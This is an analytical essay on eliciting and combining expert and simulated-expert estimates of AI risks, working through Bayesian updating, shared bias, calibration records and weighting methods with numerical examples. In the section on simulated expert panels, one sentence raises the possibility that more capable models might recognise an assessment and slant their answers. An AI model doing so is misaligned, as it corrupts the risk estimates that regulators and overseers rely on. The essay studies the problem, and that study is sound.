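Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine repeating the trial with newer models. The panel's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A straight line through the first two answers has r = 0.2% and A = 2% and gives 1.2% for the third, so the formula describes the panel's answers quite well.

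| Step | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C: AI matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| L: novices with AI who complete the laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| A: outbreak risk if every novice could do the work | About 2% a year (implied) | No record |

Suppose an expert in early 2025 accepted these values of r and A, expected L to be 27%, and put C at 20%. Her estimate of the annual risk would be 0.2% + 0.20 × 0.27 × 2%, or 0.31%. If she accepts the test as a measure of the capability, C becomes 1 once AI has passed it, and her estimate rises to 0.74%. Replacing her 27% with the trial's 5.2% then lowers the estimate to 0.30%.

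The two errors almost cancel because she was too low by a factor of 5 on one step and too high by a factor of about 5 on the next. A decision maker who corrected only her timing would more than double her estimate and end up further from the answer that uses both results. Neither result provides evidence about A. The risk is 1.2% if the right value of A is ten times higher than she thinks and 0.21% if it is ten times lower.

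For a capability that AI hasn't reached yet, we have to convert an expert's timing bias into a change in probability. Suppose her forecast for its arrival is a bell curve centred on mid-2032 with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, which gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If her past dates have been three years too late on average, correcting for this moves the curve to mid-2029 and raises the chance to 33%. C and the product both triple, while L and A don't change.

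The likelihood uses the logarithm of the product, which is a sum with one term for each of the three steps, so the expert's bias on it is the sum of her biases on the steps. If the decision maker thinks these biases are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the total bias has a standard deviation of 1.73. A perfect record on timing would remove the first bias, but this would only reduce the standard deviation of the total to 1.41.

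An expert's record on timing would help with A if experts who underestimate capabilities also tend to underestimate harm, but the available evidence makes that a weak assumption. The 2025 study found that experts expected AI to do well on the virology test later than it did, while the next panel overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory.

Even the evidence on L is thin. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so the panel's forecast of 27% was clearly too high. But the panel had also predicted 12% for the internet group, implying that AI would slightly more than double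 the success rate, and the trial's 95% interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes this prediction. The novices with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The step from capability to skill looks much shorter on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use AI for up to 13 hours did much better than those who couldn't, and they beat experts on several benchmarks. A decision maker should therefore give an expert separate values of L for designing something and for making it.

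Experts' answers about what they would believe if a capability arrived may also be unreliable. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After AI had matched them, Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and the median was still 0.3%. The panels contained different people, and the later one may have expected better safeguards, but these differences would need to have a large effect to cancel out the predicted fivefold rise.

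AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to conditional ones.

### How many scored questions are enough

Even for timing, a short record is weak evidence of how well calibrated an expert is. Suppose an expert answers questions with 80% confidence. She may be calibrated and right 80% of the time, or overconfident and right only 65%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she is calibrated by 0.80/0.65, or 1.23. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.20/0.35, or 0.57, so one wrong answer cancels almost three correct ones.

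If she is calibrated, the average gain in log-odds per question is

0.8 × ln(0.80/0.65) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.35) = 0.054

One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Moving a decision maker from 50% to 95% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 20, which is ln 20 = 3.0 nats. At 0.054 nats per question, that takes about 55 independent questions.

| The expert is right 80% of the time, and the alternative is | Nats per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
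| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.193 | 16 |
| 65% | 0.054 | 55 |
| 75% | 0.007 | 428 |

These are averages, and luck matters a lot. After 55 questions, a calibrated expert still has about a 12% chance of a record that looks more like the overconfident expert's. The decision maker would need about 100 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

The tournament's four AI results separated the groups faster because the groups' probabilities differed by factors of two to four. Two camps that give 50% and 55% would take about 600 questions to separate, and top forecasters are often this close together. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals outscored the ten best AI forecasting systems over a season by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

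The decision maker needs even more questions when their outcomes are correlated. A new training method that makes models better at mathematics may raise scores on every mathematics benchmark in the same year, and an expert who failed to foresee it will be wrong on all of them. After her first miss, the decision maker learns little more from the second and third.

The formula for the effective number of experts also roughly applies to questions. If questions come in groups of five, and her results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, each group counts as 5/3 independent questions, so she needs about 165 questions instead of 55. If her results on every pair of questions have a correlation of even 0.1, no record can count as more than ten independent questions. On average, even an endless record would then favour the right answer by less than 2 to 1. Spreading questions over different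 years and kinds of AI progress therefore helps more than adding another benchmark of the same kind.

Records of this length take years to collect. The tournament produced 38 answers in about three years, across all its subjects. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Four years later, Prieto (2023) counted 69 with clear answers in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. That would be enough if the questions were independent, but they almost certainly weren't, because they all concerned one technology over four years.

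An expert who scores well on forecasts near 80% may still be poorly calibrated at 0.3%. Events she calls 0.3% likely might happen only 0.03% of the time. If she is calibrated, we would need about 710 independent questions for the evidence to favor 0.3% over 0.03% by 20 to 1. People's estimates of small probabilities can also be very unstable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of roughly a million. Expert forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but scores on benchmark questions can't confirm that.

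Very long records have a similar limit. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened well, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Questions that would separate the camps

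Organisers can learn more from each question by choosing ones on which the camps disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

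Probability theory limits how much any such answer can move the sceptics. Their probability of a catastrophe after an event can't exceed their present probability divided by the probability they give the event. If they think the event is 10% likely, it can raise their 0.12% to at most 1.2%. An event could raise it to 20% only if they now consider that event at most 0.6% likely.

Benchmark results are rarely that surprising. Even the superforecasters of 2022 had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%. An event of that probability could raise the sceptics' 0.12% probability of catastrophe to at most 5.2%, and it would reach 5.2% only if they thought a catastrophe was impossible without that event. Questions about the later steps, such as whether an AI system has caused a serious outbreak or taken actions that its developers could not stop, could change the sceptics' forecasts more.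 But if the sceptics are right, most of those questions will resolve as "no", and each "no" will barely change anyone's mind.

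## How far do the assumptions move an AI risk estimate?

Regulators and developers have to estimate AI risks before most of the questions about them have answers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups asked panels of experts for numerical estimates. The studies described here treated every expert alike, and none of their rules for combining estimates allowed for the whole panel erring in the same direction. Whether that matters depends on the decision maker's prior, as an example with five experts shows.

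### How current studies combine their experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, using a three-round Delphi process. Each expert divided her probability among five levels of harm in the next five years, and the study averaged the results. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

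The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, so it would shrink if more experts took part. It does not account for shared bias. If a decision maker with no other information thinks such experts share a bias of unknown direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the 95% range for the true probability would run from about 4% to about two thirds. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

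Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked fewer experts for much more detail in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

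The experts had to estimate this model's ten factors for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task that an AI system could solve on a hacking benchmark. Each expert therefore had to give as many as 50 estimates, and every estimate consisted of four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within the range.

The procedure was a modified Delphi method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first answered alone. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the answers and the reasons for them. Afterward, each expert answered again in private and didn't have to agree with the others.

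To combine the second answers, a program picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from her distributions, and calculates the annual loss. After many repetitions, the results form an equal-weight mixture of the experts' opinions. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves any tendency she has to give high or low answers throughout. But the expected loss is still the arithmetic mean of the expected losses implied by their answers.

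A mixture is wide when experts disagree, so it avoids the false precision of the normal model in the earlier hospital example. But its width depends only on what the experts said. If all nine experts overestimated by 20% each of ten factors that are multiplied together, the result would be 6.2 times too high, and the distribution would not show the error.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This check compares experts only with the consensus, and Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts might be far from the true value.

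Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the study's choices in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They left out copulas and hierarchical priors to keep the method simple. In their model, copulas would have described how the steps of an attack depend on each other, but wouldn't have dealt with errors that the experts share.

They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong numbers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and he objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance that attackers could run their own code on a victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. So a reviewer can catch a large mistake that other experts would recognise, but not one he would have made himself.

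When researchers in this literature use Bayes' theorem, they usually apply it after expert judgement has set the prior. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using expert judgement as the prior and updating it on data such as the results of new tests. A supra-Bayesian decision maker would treat the experts' judgements as data too. Adopting the panel's average as the prior means assuming that the panel is unbiased and that the decision maker has nothing to add.

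The 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists as an open problem how to combine expert judgement with test results and incident records in a principled way. It also notes that most current models assume their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified.

### Panels of simulated experts

Experts take weeks or months to fill in one model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and took the arithmetic mean of the five answers.

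Human and simulated expert panels both answered the ransomware questions. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk more than ten times the simulated panel's.

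The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but that is weak evidence that they are right. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) put the same ransomware questions to five simulated experts on each of two language models. In the first round, different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the experts read a summary of one another's answers, the gap between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

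If these gaps reflect ordinary random errors, the experts on one model are correlated at about 0.8 in the first round and 0.99 after the discussion. Five of them are worth about 1.2 independent experts at first and 1.0 afterwards. Even this overstates their worth, because the gap between the two language models doesn't include errors they share.

One question produced such an error. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the payment is $550,000. The experts had to estimate how AI would change the size of that payment. On both language models, four of the five simulated experts instead started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the recorded reasoning and reworded the question. GPT-5.1, one of the two models, then gave answers within 6% of the human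 median at every level of AI ability.

Simulated panels do have an advantage for a supra-Bayesian, since they can easily answer calibration questions. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how often various AI agents succeed on three hacking benchmarks. For the two most advanced language models, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates, but the simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true rate in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A decision maker could use that record to widen the ranges. But the record covers benchmark scores, so it is little help in judging errors in estimates of how many criminals will attack.

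Lorenz and Fritz combined the answers by mean, median or equal weights, depending on the kind of quantity, and did not account for the measured errors in the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns of circularity, because the systems giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. More capable models might recognise an assessment and slant their answers.

### Five experts and a limit of 1%

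Suppose five experts put the annual risk of a serious AI-enabled attack at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and a regulator has set a hypothetical limit of 1% a year. The arithmetic mean, which is also the probability of an attack under an equal-weight mixture, is 8.8%. About two thirds of that comes from the expert who said 30%. The median is 3%, and averaging the log-odds gives 2.6%. All three estimates are above the limit, but none includes what the regulator believed beforehand.

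The regulator can use the quantity model, which treats the true annual risk as a point on the log-odds scale that each expert estimates with some error. The five reports have log-odds of −6.91, −4.60, −3.48, −2.20 and −0.85. Their mean is −3.60 and their variance is 5.37, a standard deviation of 2.3. If all of this disagreement comes from independent errors, the variance of the panel's mean is 5.37/5, or 1.07.

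A shared bias adds its variance to that of the panel's mean, however many experts there are. If the bias has an unknown direction and a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the mean is 1.07 + 4 = 5.07.

The panel's weight in the posterior is

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the panel's mean)

With a prior standard deviation of 2, the prior variance is 4. The weight is 4/5.07 = 0.79 without shared bias and 4/9.07 = 0.44 with it. The posterior then has

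centre = prior centre + weight × (panel's mean − prior centre)

variance = (1 − weight) × prior variance

A prior median of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91. Without shared bias, the posterior centre is −6.91 + 0.79 × 3.30 = −4.30, which is a risk of 1.3%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.92, so the 90% range in log-odds is −4.30 ± 1.51, or a risk of 0.30% to 5.8%. The table shows the same calculation for a prior median of 10% and for the case with shared bias.

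| Prior median | Standard deviation of shared bias | Posterior median | 90% range | Chance that the true risk is above 1% | Probability of an attack this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1.3% | 0.30% to 5.8% | 62% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.43% | 0.04% to 4.8% | 28% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 3.5% | 0.80% to 14% | 92% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 5.6% | 0.51% to 41% | 88% | 11% |

Allowing for shared bias pulls each posterior back towards its prior. The estimate of someone who began at 0.1% falls by two thirds, from above the limit to below it, while the estimate of someone who began at 10% rises. The ratio between the two posterior medians therefore grows from 2.6 to 13.

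If there is no shared bias, a panel mean of −3.60 is 64 times as likely when the true risk is 10% as when it is 0.1%. With the shared bias, this likelihood ratio falls to 2.4. These five experts' estimates can therefore settle a dispute between 0.1% and 10% only for people who already believe that such experts don't share a bias.

The last column gives the posterior mean, which for a rare hazard is higher than the median. With a prior of 0.1% and shared bias, the median is 0.43%, but the mean, which is the probability of an attack, is 1.2%. A regulator with a 1% limit would therefore find the risk below the limit using the median and above it using the mean. If the limit applies to the probability of an attack, all four sets of assumptions exceed it.

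The same distinction applies to the prior. Someone whose prior has a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 2 already gives an attack a probability of 0.64%. If they think the probability of an attack is 0.1%, they need a lower median or a narrower prior.

Recruiting more experts would barely help. As the panel grows, the variance of its mean falls from 5.07 towards 4, so its weight rises from 0.44 to at most 0.50. If the panel's average stayed the same, the posterior medians with shared bias would move from 0.43% and 5.6% to, at most, 0.52% and 5.2%. Learning about the bias would help more. Evidence that halved the bias's standard deviation, from 2 to 1, would raise the weight of the original five experts to 0.66 and move the medians to 0.87% and 4.2%.

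### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result changes when its inputs change. The starting case has a prior median of 0.1% and shared bias, and its posterior median was 0.43%. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Changed to | Posterior median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior median (0.1%) | 1% or 10% | 1.5% or 5.6% |
| Prior standard deviation (2) | 1 or 3 | 0.17% or 0.82% |
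| Standard deviation of shared bias (2) | 4 or 0 | 0.19% or 1.3% |
| Expected shared bias (0) | +1 or −1 | 0.28% or 0.66% |
| Variance of individual errors (5.37) | 44.4 or 1.93 | 0.22% or 0.48% |
| Panel (all five experts) | without the 30% or without the 0.1% | 0.31% or 0.58% |

The prior median moves the estimate most, followed by the assumptions that set the panel's weight. The variance of the individual errors matters less, although five reports are far too few to estimate it well (its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.93 to 44.4).

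Removing one expert moves the posterior median by less than a factor of 1.5, but would move the arithmetic mean from 8.8% to 3.5% or 11%, depending on which expert is removed. A regulator's main concern should therefore be who is on the panel when using the arithmetic mean, and the prior when using this model.

Changing one assumption at a time can hide how two of them interact. Changing the prior from 0.1% to 10% changes the estimate by a factor of 2.6 or 13, depending on the assumed shared bias. A table of single changes shows only one of these factors, which is a good reason to publish the combinations as well.

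Discussion among the experts can also affect the result. If it brought all five experts halfway to the panel's mean, the variance would fall from 5.37 to 1.34, and a decision maker who treated the revised answers as independent would be more confident in the panel. Without shared bias, the posterior from the 0.1% prior would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%, even though the panel's mean hadn't moved. This increase is justified only if the experts corrected each other's mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty in simulated panels from the first round and from disagreement between language models, because the spread of the final answers is too small.

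*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for checking predictions against real catastrophes, which nobody can do yet. The analysis can't show that a model is right, but if the result hardly changes when an input varies widely, mistakes in that input matter less. The workshop participants also observed that some decisions need less accuracy than others. If one safeguard would halve the odds of an attack and another would cut them by a fifth at the same cost, the first is the better choice whether the risk is 0.43% or 5.6%. But whether to allow the system at all depends on whether the estimate is above or below the limit.

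### Whose prior should count?

Bayesian theory describes how one person should update one prior, but a decision about an AI system affects people with many different priors, some of whom have a stake in the answer. In the example, the 0.1% prior could be a developer's and the 10% prior a regulator's.

It is reasonable to listen to the developer, because it knows its own safeguards and may have run tests nobody else has seen. But it loses money if the estimate is above the limit. The regulator has incentives too, since people may blame it for an attack it failed to prevent but seldom notice a useful product it delayed.

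Asking what the prior is based on is one way to hold the developer or the regulator accountable. The regulator's 10% gives odds 111 times those given by the developer's 0.1%. If the developer's lower figure comes from private tests, the developer should present those tests as evidence so that others can judge whether they are strong enough to justify such a difference. If it has no such evidence, it is asking everyone else to accept its opinion. The regulator should likewise explain the basis for its 10%.

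Another option, which Hartley and French advise when there is no particular decision maker, is to choose a prior that carries as little information as possible. With a nearly flat prior on the log-odds scale, the posterior median in the example is 2.6%, with or without shared bias. But with shared bias, the 90% range runs from 0.07% to 53%, and the probability of an attack is about 10%. A flat prior treats very high risks as just as plausible as very low ones before the experts give their opinions, which few people believe about a rare hazard. It avoids favouring the developer or the regulator, but choosing it still has a large effect on the estimate.

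The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, replaces these priors with the beliefs of an imaginary person. *SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) explains that a facilitator guides a group of experts who share information and work towards a consensus. The experts first give individual judgements and discuss them. The facilitator then asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing those judgements and hearing the discussion. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) presents this observer as part of how SHELF obtains a single distribution from several experts.

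This makes agreement easier, because the experts don't have to give up their own opinions. The expert who said 0.1% can accept that a fair observer would take the 30% seriously, and the expert who said 30% can accept the same about the 0.1%. The observer is in much the same position as a supra-Bayesian decision maker.

However, the observer's beliefs come from the panel. Experts who all overestimate a risk will probably imagine an observer who overestimates it too, and they would have trouble estimating how large their shared bias might be. Impartiality also doesn't determine a prior. It rules out choosing 0.1% because that figure helps the company, but two people with nothing to gain could still start from 0.1% and 10% if they drew different lessons from earlier technologies.

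The idea is more useful as a standard for how people should make judgements than as a source of numbers. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes judgement as necessarily subjective but argues that people should make it as carefully, objectively and scientifically as possible. A regulator could ask a small group of people who are not on the panel and have no stake in the decision to write down a prior and an allowance for shared bias, with reasons. The group would act as the observer without having to imagine how someone else views its own opinions.

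### Gaming the estimate

Writing down the prior before the panel reports stops anyone from choosing it to get the answer they want, but they could still influence the result in other ways.

A developer with a prior of 0.1% can lower its median estimate from 1.3% to 0.43%, below the 1% limit, without criticising any of the experts. It only has to argue that all of them might be wrong in the same direction, and that nobody knows which direction. This may well be true. A campaigner with a prior of 10% can use the same argument to raise their estimate from 3.5% to 5.6%. General doubt about experts therefore helps whoever has the more extreme prior. The allowance for shared bias needs as much scrutiny as the prior, so the developer and the campaigner should have to use the same allowance unless they can explain the difference.

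Experts can also exaggerate. Suppose the expert who believes 0.1% says 0.0001% instead. The arithmetic mean stays at 8.8%, but the estimate from averaging log-odds drops from 2.6% to 0.68%, and the posterior median under the 0.1% prior with shared bias drops from 0.43% to 0.23%. If the expert who believes 30% says 90% instead, the arithmetic mean jumps to 21%, while that posterior median rises only to 0.56%. Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of exaggeration, so experts who know which method the regulator uses can tell which way to exaggerate. Using a t-distribution for the errors would reduce the influence of all extreme reports, including honest ones.

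### Publishing a range of posteriors

When reasonable people disagree about the prior, the regulator can publish the posterior for several priors, along with the individual reports, the assumed biases and the formula. Readers who reject all the listed priors can then use their own. In the example, the published medians would range from 0.43% to 5.6%.

This range includes the limit, so the developer can quote one end and its critics the other. The regulator can make the result more useful by stating the prior at which the answer changes. The posterior median exceeds 1% for anyone whose prior median is above 0.46% with shared bias, or above 0.025% without it. If the limit applies to the probability of an attack, the threshold with shared bias is about 0.07%. People who otherwise disagree can then argue about whether a prior below the threshold is reasonable.

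Sometimes a regulator needs a single number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests combining several models and points to Bayesian model averaging, a method used in climate science and epidemiology that weights each model by how well it has predicted the data. In the five-expert example, the regulator could start by giving each prior a 50% chance of being the better one. With shared bias, the panel's mean was 1.6 times as likely under the 10% prior as under the 0.1% prior, so the weight on the 10% prior rises to 62%. The probability of an attack is then 0.62 × 11% + 0.38 × 1.2%, or about 7.3%. Most of this figure comes from the higher prior, and the panel has hardly changed the weights on the two priors. A regulator who publishes 7.3% should therefore also publish the 11% and 1.2% estimates behind it.

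The regulator should also say in advance what will trigger action. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper estimates, whereas rougher estimates may be good enough for ranking safeguards. A cautious rule might block a system if any prior on an agreed list puts the probability of an attack above 1%, while a more permissive rule might block it only if the weighted average of those probabilities is above 1%. These rules reflect different attitudes to risk, and choosing between them is a political decision that the regulator can't delegate to a panel or formula.

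Publishing a model in full is risky when it describes how to carry out an attack. The workshop participants favoured sharing the broad findings widely and giving the detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. But this risk is a weak reason to hide a prior, since an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a regulator started at 10% or assumed a shared bias with a standard deviation of 2.

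The participants also thought that no organisation should both help build a risk model and audit it. Some wanted developers to supply at least a basic model, which outside evaluators could challenge or extend with their own information. The developer could then describe the system and its safeguards, while someone outside the company set the prior and the allowance for shared bias.

All these assumptions can go out of date. The participants recommended recording each one with its evidence and the modeller's confidence in it, and reviewing the record after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack. If the regulator changes the prior or the assumed bias, it should publish the new estimate alongside the one the old assumptions would give, so that readers can see how much of the change came from new evidence about the hazard.

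## Do subjective judgements of reliability beat equal weights?

In the five-expert example, the regulator assumed the same spread for each expert and one bias for all of them, without judging which expert was best. Yet its posterior medians ranged from 0.43% to 5.6%, while the mean of the five answers was 8.8%. Giving every expert the same influence is a separate decision from adopting the mean of their probabilities. People who recommend "equal weights" usually mean both, so a study's result for or against equal weights may be evidence about either.

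### Equal influence without the plain mean

Suppose Anna puts a risk at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%. A decision maker with no reason to distinguish them thinks the reverse, Anna at 10% and Ben at 1%, is equally likely whatever the truth is. Both cases therefore have the same likelihood and lead to the same posterior, whatever the prior and however many experts there are. Experts whose reports can be swapped without changing the likelihood are exchangeable, and Bayes' theorem gives them equal influence.

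The table combines the two reports with a prior of 0.1% rather than taking their plain mean. For the rows about a rate, the prior has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, each expert's own error has a standard deviation of 1, and the result is the posterior median.

| How the decision maker combines 1% and 10% | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 5.5% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 3.2% |
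| Estimates of a rate, no shared bias | 2.2% |
| Estimates of a rate, shared bias with a standard deviation of 2 | 0.5% |
| Forecasts of an event, separate evidence, calibrated experts | 53% |
| Forecasts of an event, separate evidence, overconfident experts (κ = 0.5) | 3.2% |

Every row would stay the same if Anna and Ben swapped answers. The results still differ by a factor of 100 because the rows are based on different assumptions, none of which involves ranking the experts. These assumptions concern the prior, shared bias, overconfidence and the source of the experts' evidence.

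Exchangeability describes what the decision maker knows, so it doesn't require the experts to be equally good. A decision maker may be sure that one of five experts is far better than the others, but if they can't say which, the five are still exchangeable. If they can tell the experts apart, they may only need to compare them. Kahn shows that the event model can work with the experts' relative accuracy, so the decision maker can judge that Anna is twice as accurate as Ben without judging how accurate either of them is.

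### How good a ranking has to be

Suppose two experts estimate a quantity with independent, unbiased errors. The first expert's errors have a variance of 1 and the second's have a variance of 2.25, so the second's typical error is half as large again. If the first gets weight w and the second gets the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2.25

The best value of w is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. A decision maker who knows the two variances but mixes up the experts would give that weight to the wrong one.

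| Weight on the better expert | Variance of the combined estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.69 (best) | 0.69 |
| 0.50 (equal) | 0.81 |
| 0.31 (best weights the wrong way round) | 1.17 |

Ranking the experts correctly lowers the variance by 0.12 compared with equal weights, and ranking them wrongly raises it by 0.36. The decision maker must therefore rank them correctly 75% of the time to break even.

The figure is the same for any two unequal variances. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, gives the general formulas for the best weights and equal weights. For two independent experts with variances v1 and v2, and a weight of ½ + d on the first, they reduce to

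variance = (v1 + v2)/4 − d(v2 − v1) + d²(v1 + v2)

The middle term is a gain if the better expert gets the extra weight and an equally large loss if the worse one does. The last term is a loss in both cases. At the best weights, the last term is half the size of the middle term, so a correct ranking gives a net gain of half the middle term, and a wrong one gives a net loss of one and a half times the middle term.

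Because the penalty grows with the square of d, a decision maker with a less reliable ranking can still improve on equal weights by tilting the weights less. Half the full tilt matches equal weights when the ranking is 62.5% accurate, and a small enough tilt improves on them at any accuracy above 50%. If p is the chance of ranking the two experts correctly, the best tilt is 2p − 1 times the full tilt, and it achieves (2p − 1)² of the full gain.

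| Chance of ranking correctly | Best weight on the favoured expert | Reduction in variance compared with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.6% |
| 75% | 0.60 | 3.7% |
| 90% | 0.65 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 14.8% |

A decision maker who admits to being only 60% sure therefore uses nearly equal weights and gains almost nothing from the difference.

Scored questions make it fairly easy to reach 75%. If the errors are normal and independent across questions, the better expert has the smaller total squared error 77% of the time after four questions and 91% after twelve. Without scored questions, the decision maker has to reach 75% using only the experts' training, employers and access to evidence.

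Weighting helps more when the differences in reliability are large, and large differences are probably easier to recognise. With error variances of 1 and 9, the best weights reduce the variance of the combined estimate from 2.5 under equal weights to 0.9. An evaluator who has spent a month testing a system might have that much of an advantage over someone who has read only the press release.

But a less accurate expert doesn't always deserve less weight. Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal whenever each expert's error variance, plus the covariances with the other experts, comes to the same total. Suppose Alice and Chloe each have an error variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with each other, while Ben has a variance of 3 and his errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The total is 3 for each of them. Ben is the least accurate, but he deserves a third of the weight because he brings independent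 information. A decision maker who correctly ranked the three by accuracy and cut Ben's weight would make the estimate worse.

Shared bias makes the ranking matter even less. Because the weights add up to 1, an uncertain shared bias adds its full variance to the combined estimate whatever the weights are. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2, as in the five-expert example, the estimate's variance is 4.69 with the best weights and 4.81 with equal weights, a reduction of only 2.5%. Similarly, Elliott proves that the advantage of the best weights disappears as the panel grows if the experts' errors have a common part and the remaining individual parts have no strong common pattern.

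Judging the direction of the panel's shared bias can reduce error much more than ranking the experts. Suppose the decision maker knows that the whole panel is off by one unit of log-odds but is unsure in which direction. Correcting the panel's mean in the right direction lowers its expected squared error by 1, and correcting it in the wrong direction raises it by 3. The decision maker again needs to be right 75% of the time for a full correction to break even, but the possible gain is more than eight times the 0.12 available from ranking the two experts. Someone assessing the panel's reliability should probably spend most of their time on how the experts might all be wrong in the same direction.

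### Weights that the data could not support

In 1999, Clemen and Winkler reviewed methods for combining experts' probability distributions in risk analysis. They recommended a simple average when the decision maker knows little about the experts' quality and how their errors depend on one another. Much of the evidence for simple averages comes from economic forecasting, where researchers can estimate weights from past errors and then test them.

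*Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (Kang, 1986) tested weights on simulated data and on four well-known forecasters' predictions of US gross national product. The weights were so unstable that the combined forecast was often no better than a simple average or some of the individual forecasts. Kang concluded that the simple average was the best technique to use in practice.

Elliott repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions about the American economy every quarter. He formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had predicted economic growth in at least 15 of the same quarters. For each group, he estimated the best weights from the first two-thirds of their shared record and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights always beat equal weights on the data used to choose them, but on the later data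 equal weights did better in more than half of the groups, often by a wide margin.

The survey also shows why there was so little to gain. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and most had strongly positive correlations. Paired forecasters also tended to have similar error variances. Elliott suggests that poor forecasters drop out or get ignored, which leaves a group whose members differ little in skill. Organisers who screen experts carefully for a panel on AI hazards may produce the same effect, and so have less to gain from ranking those who remain.

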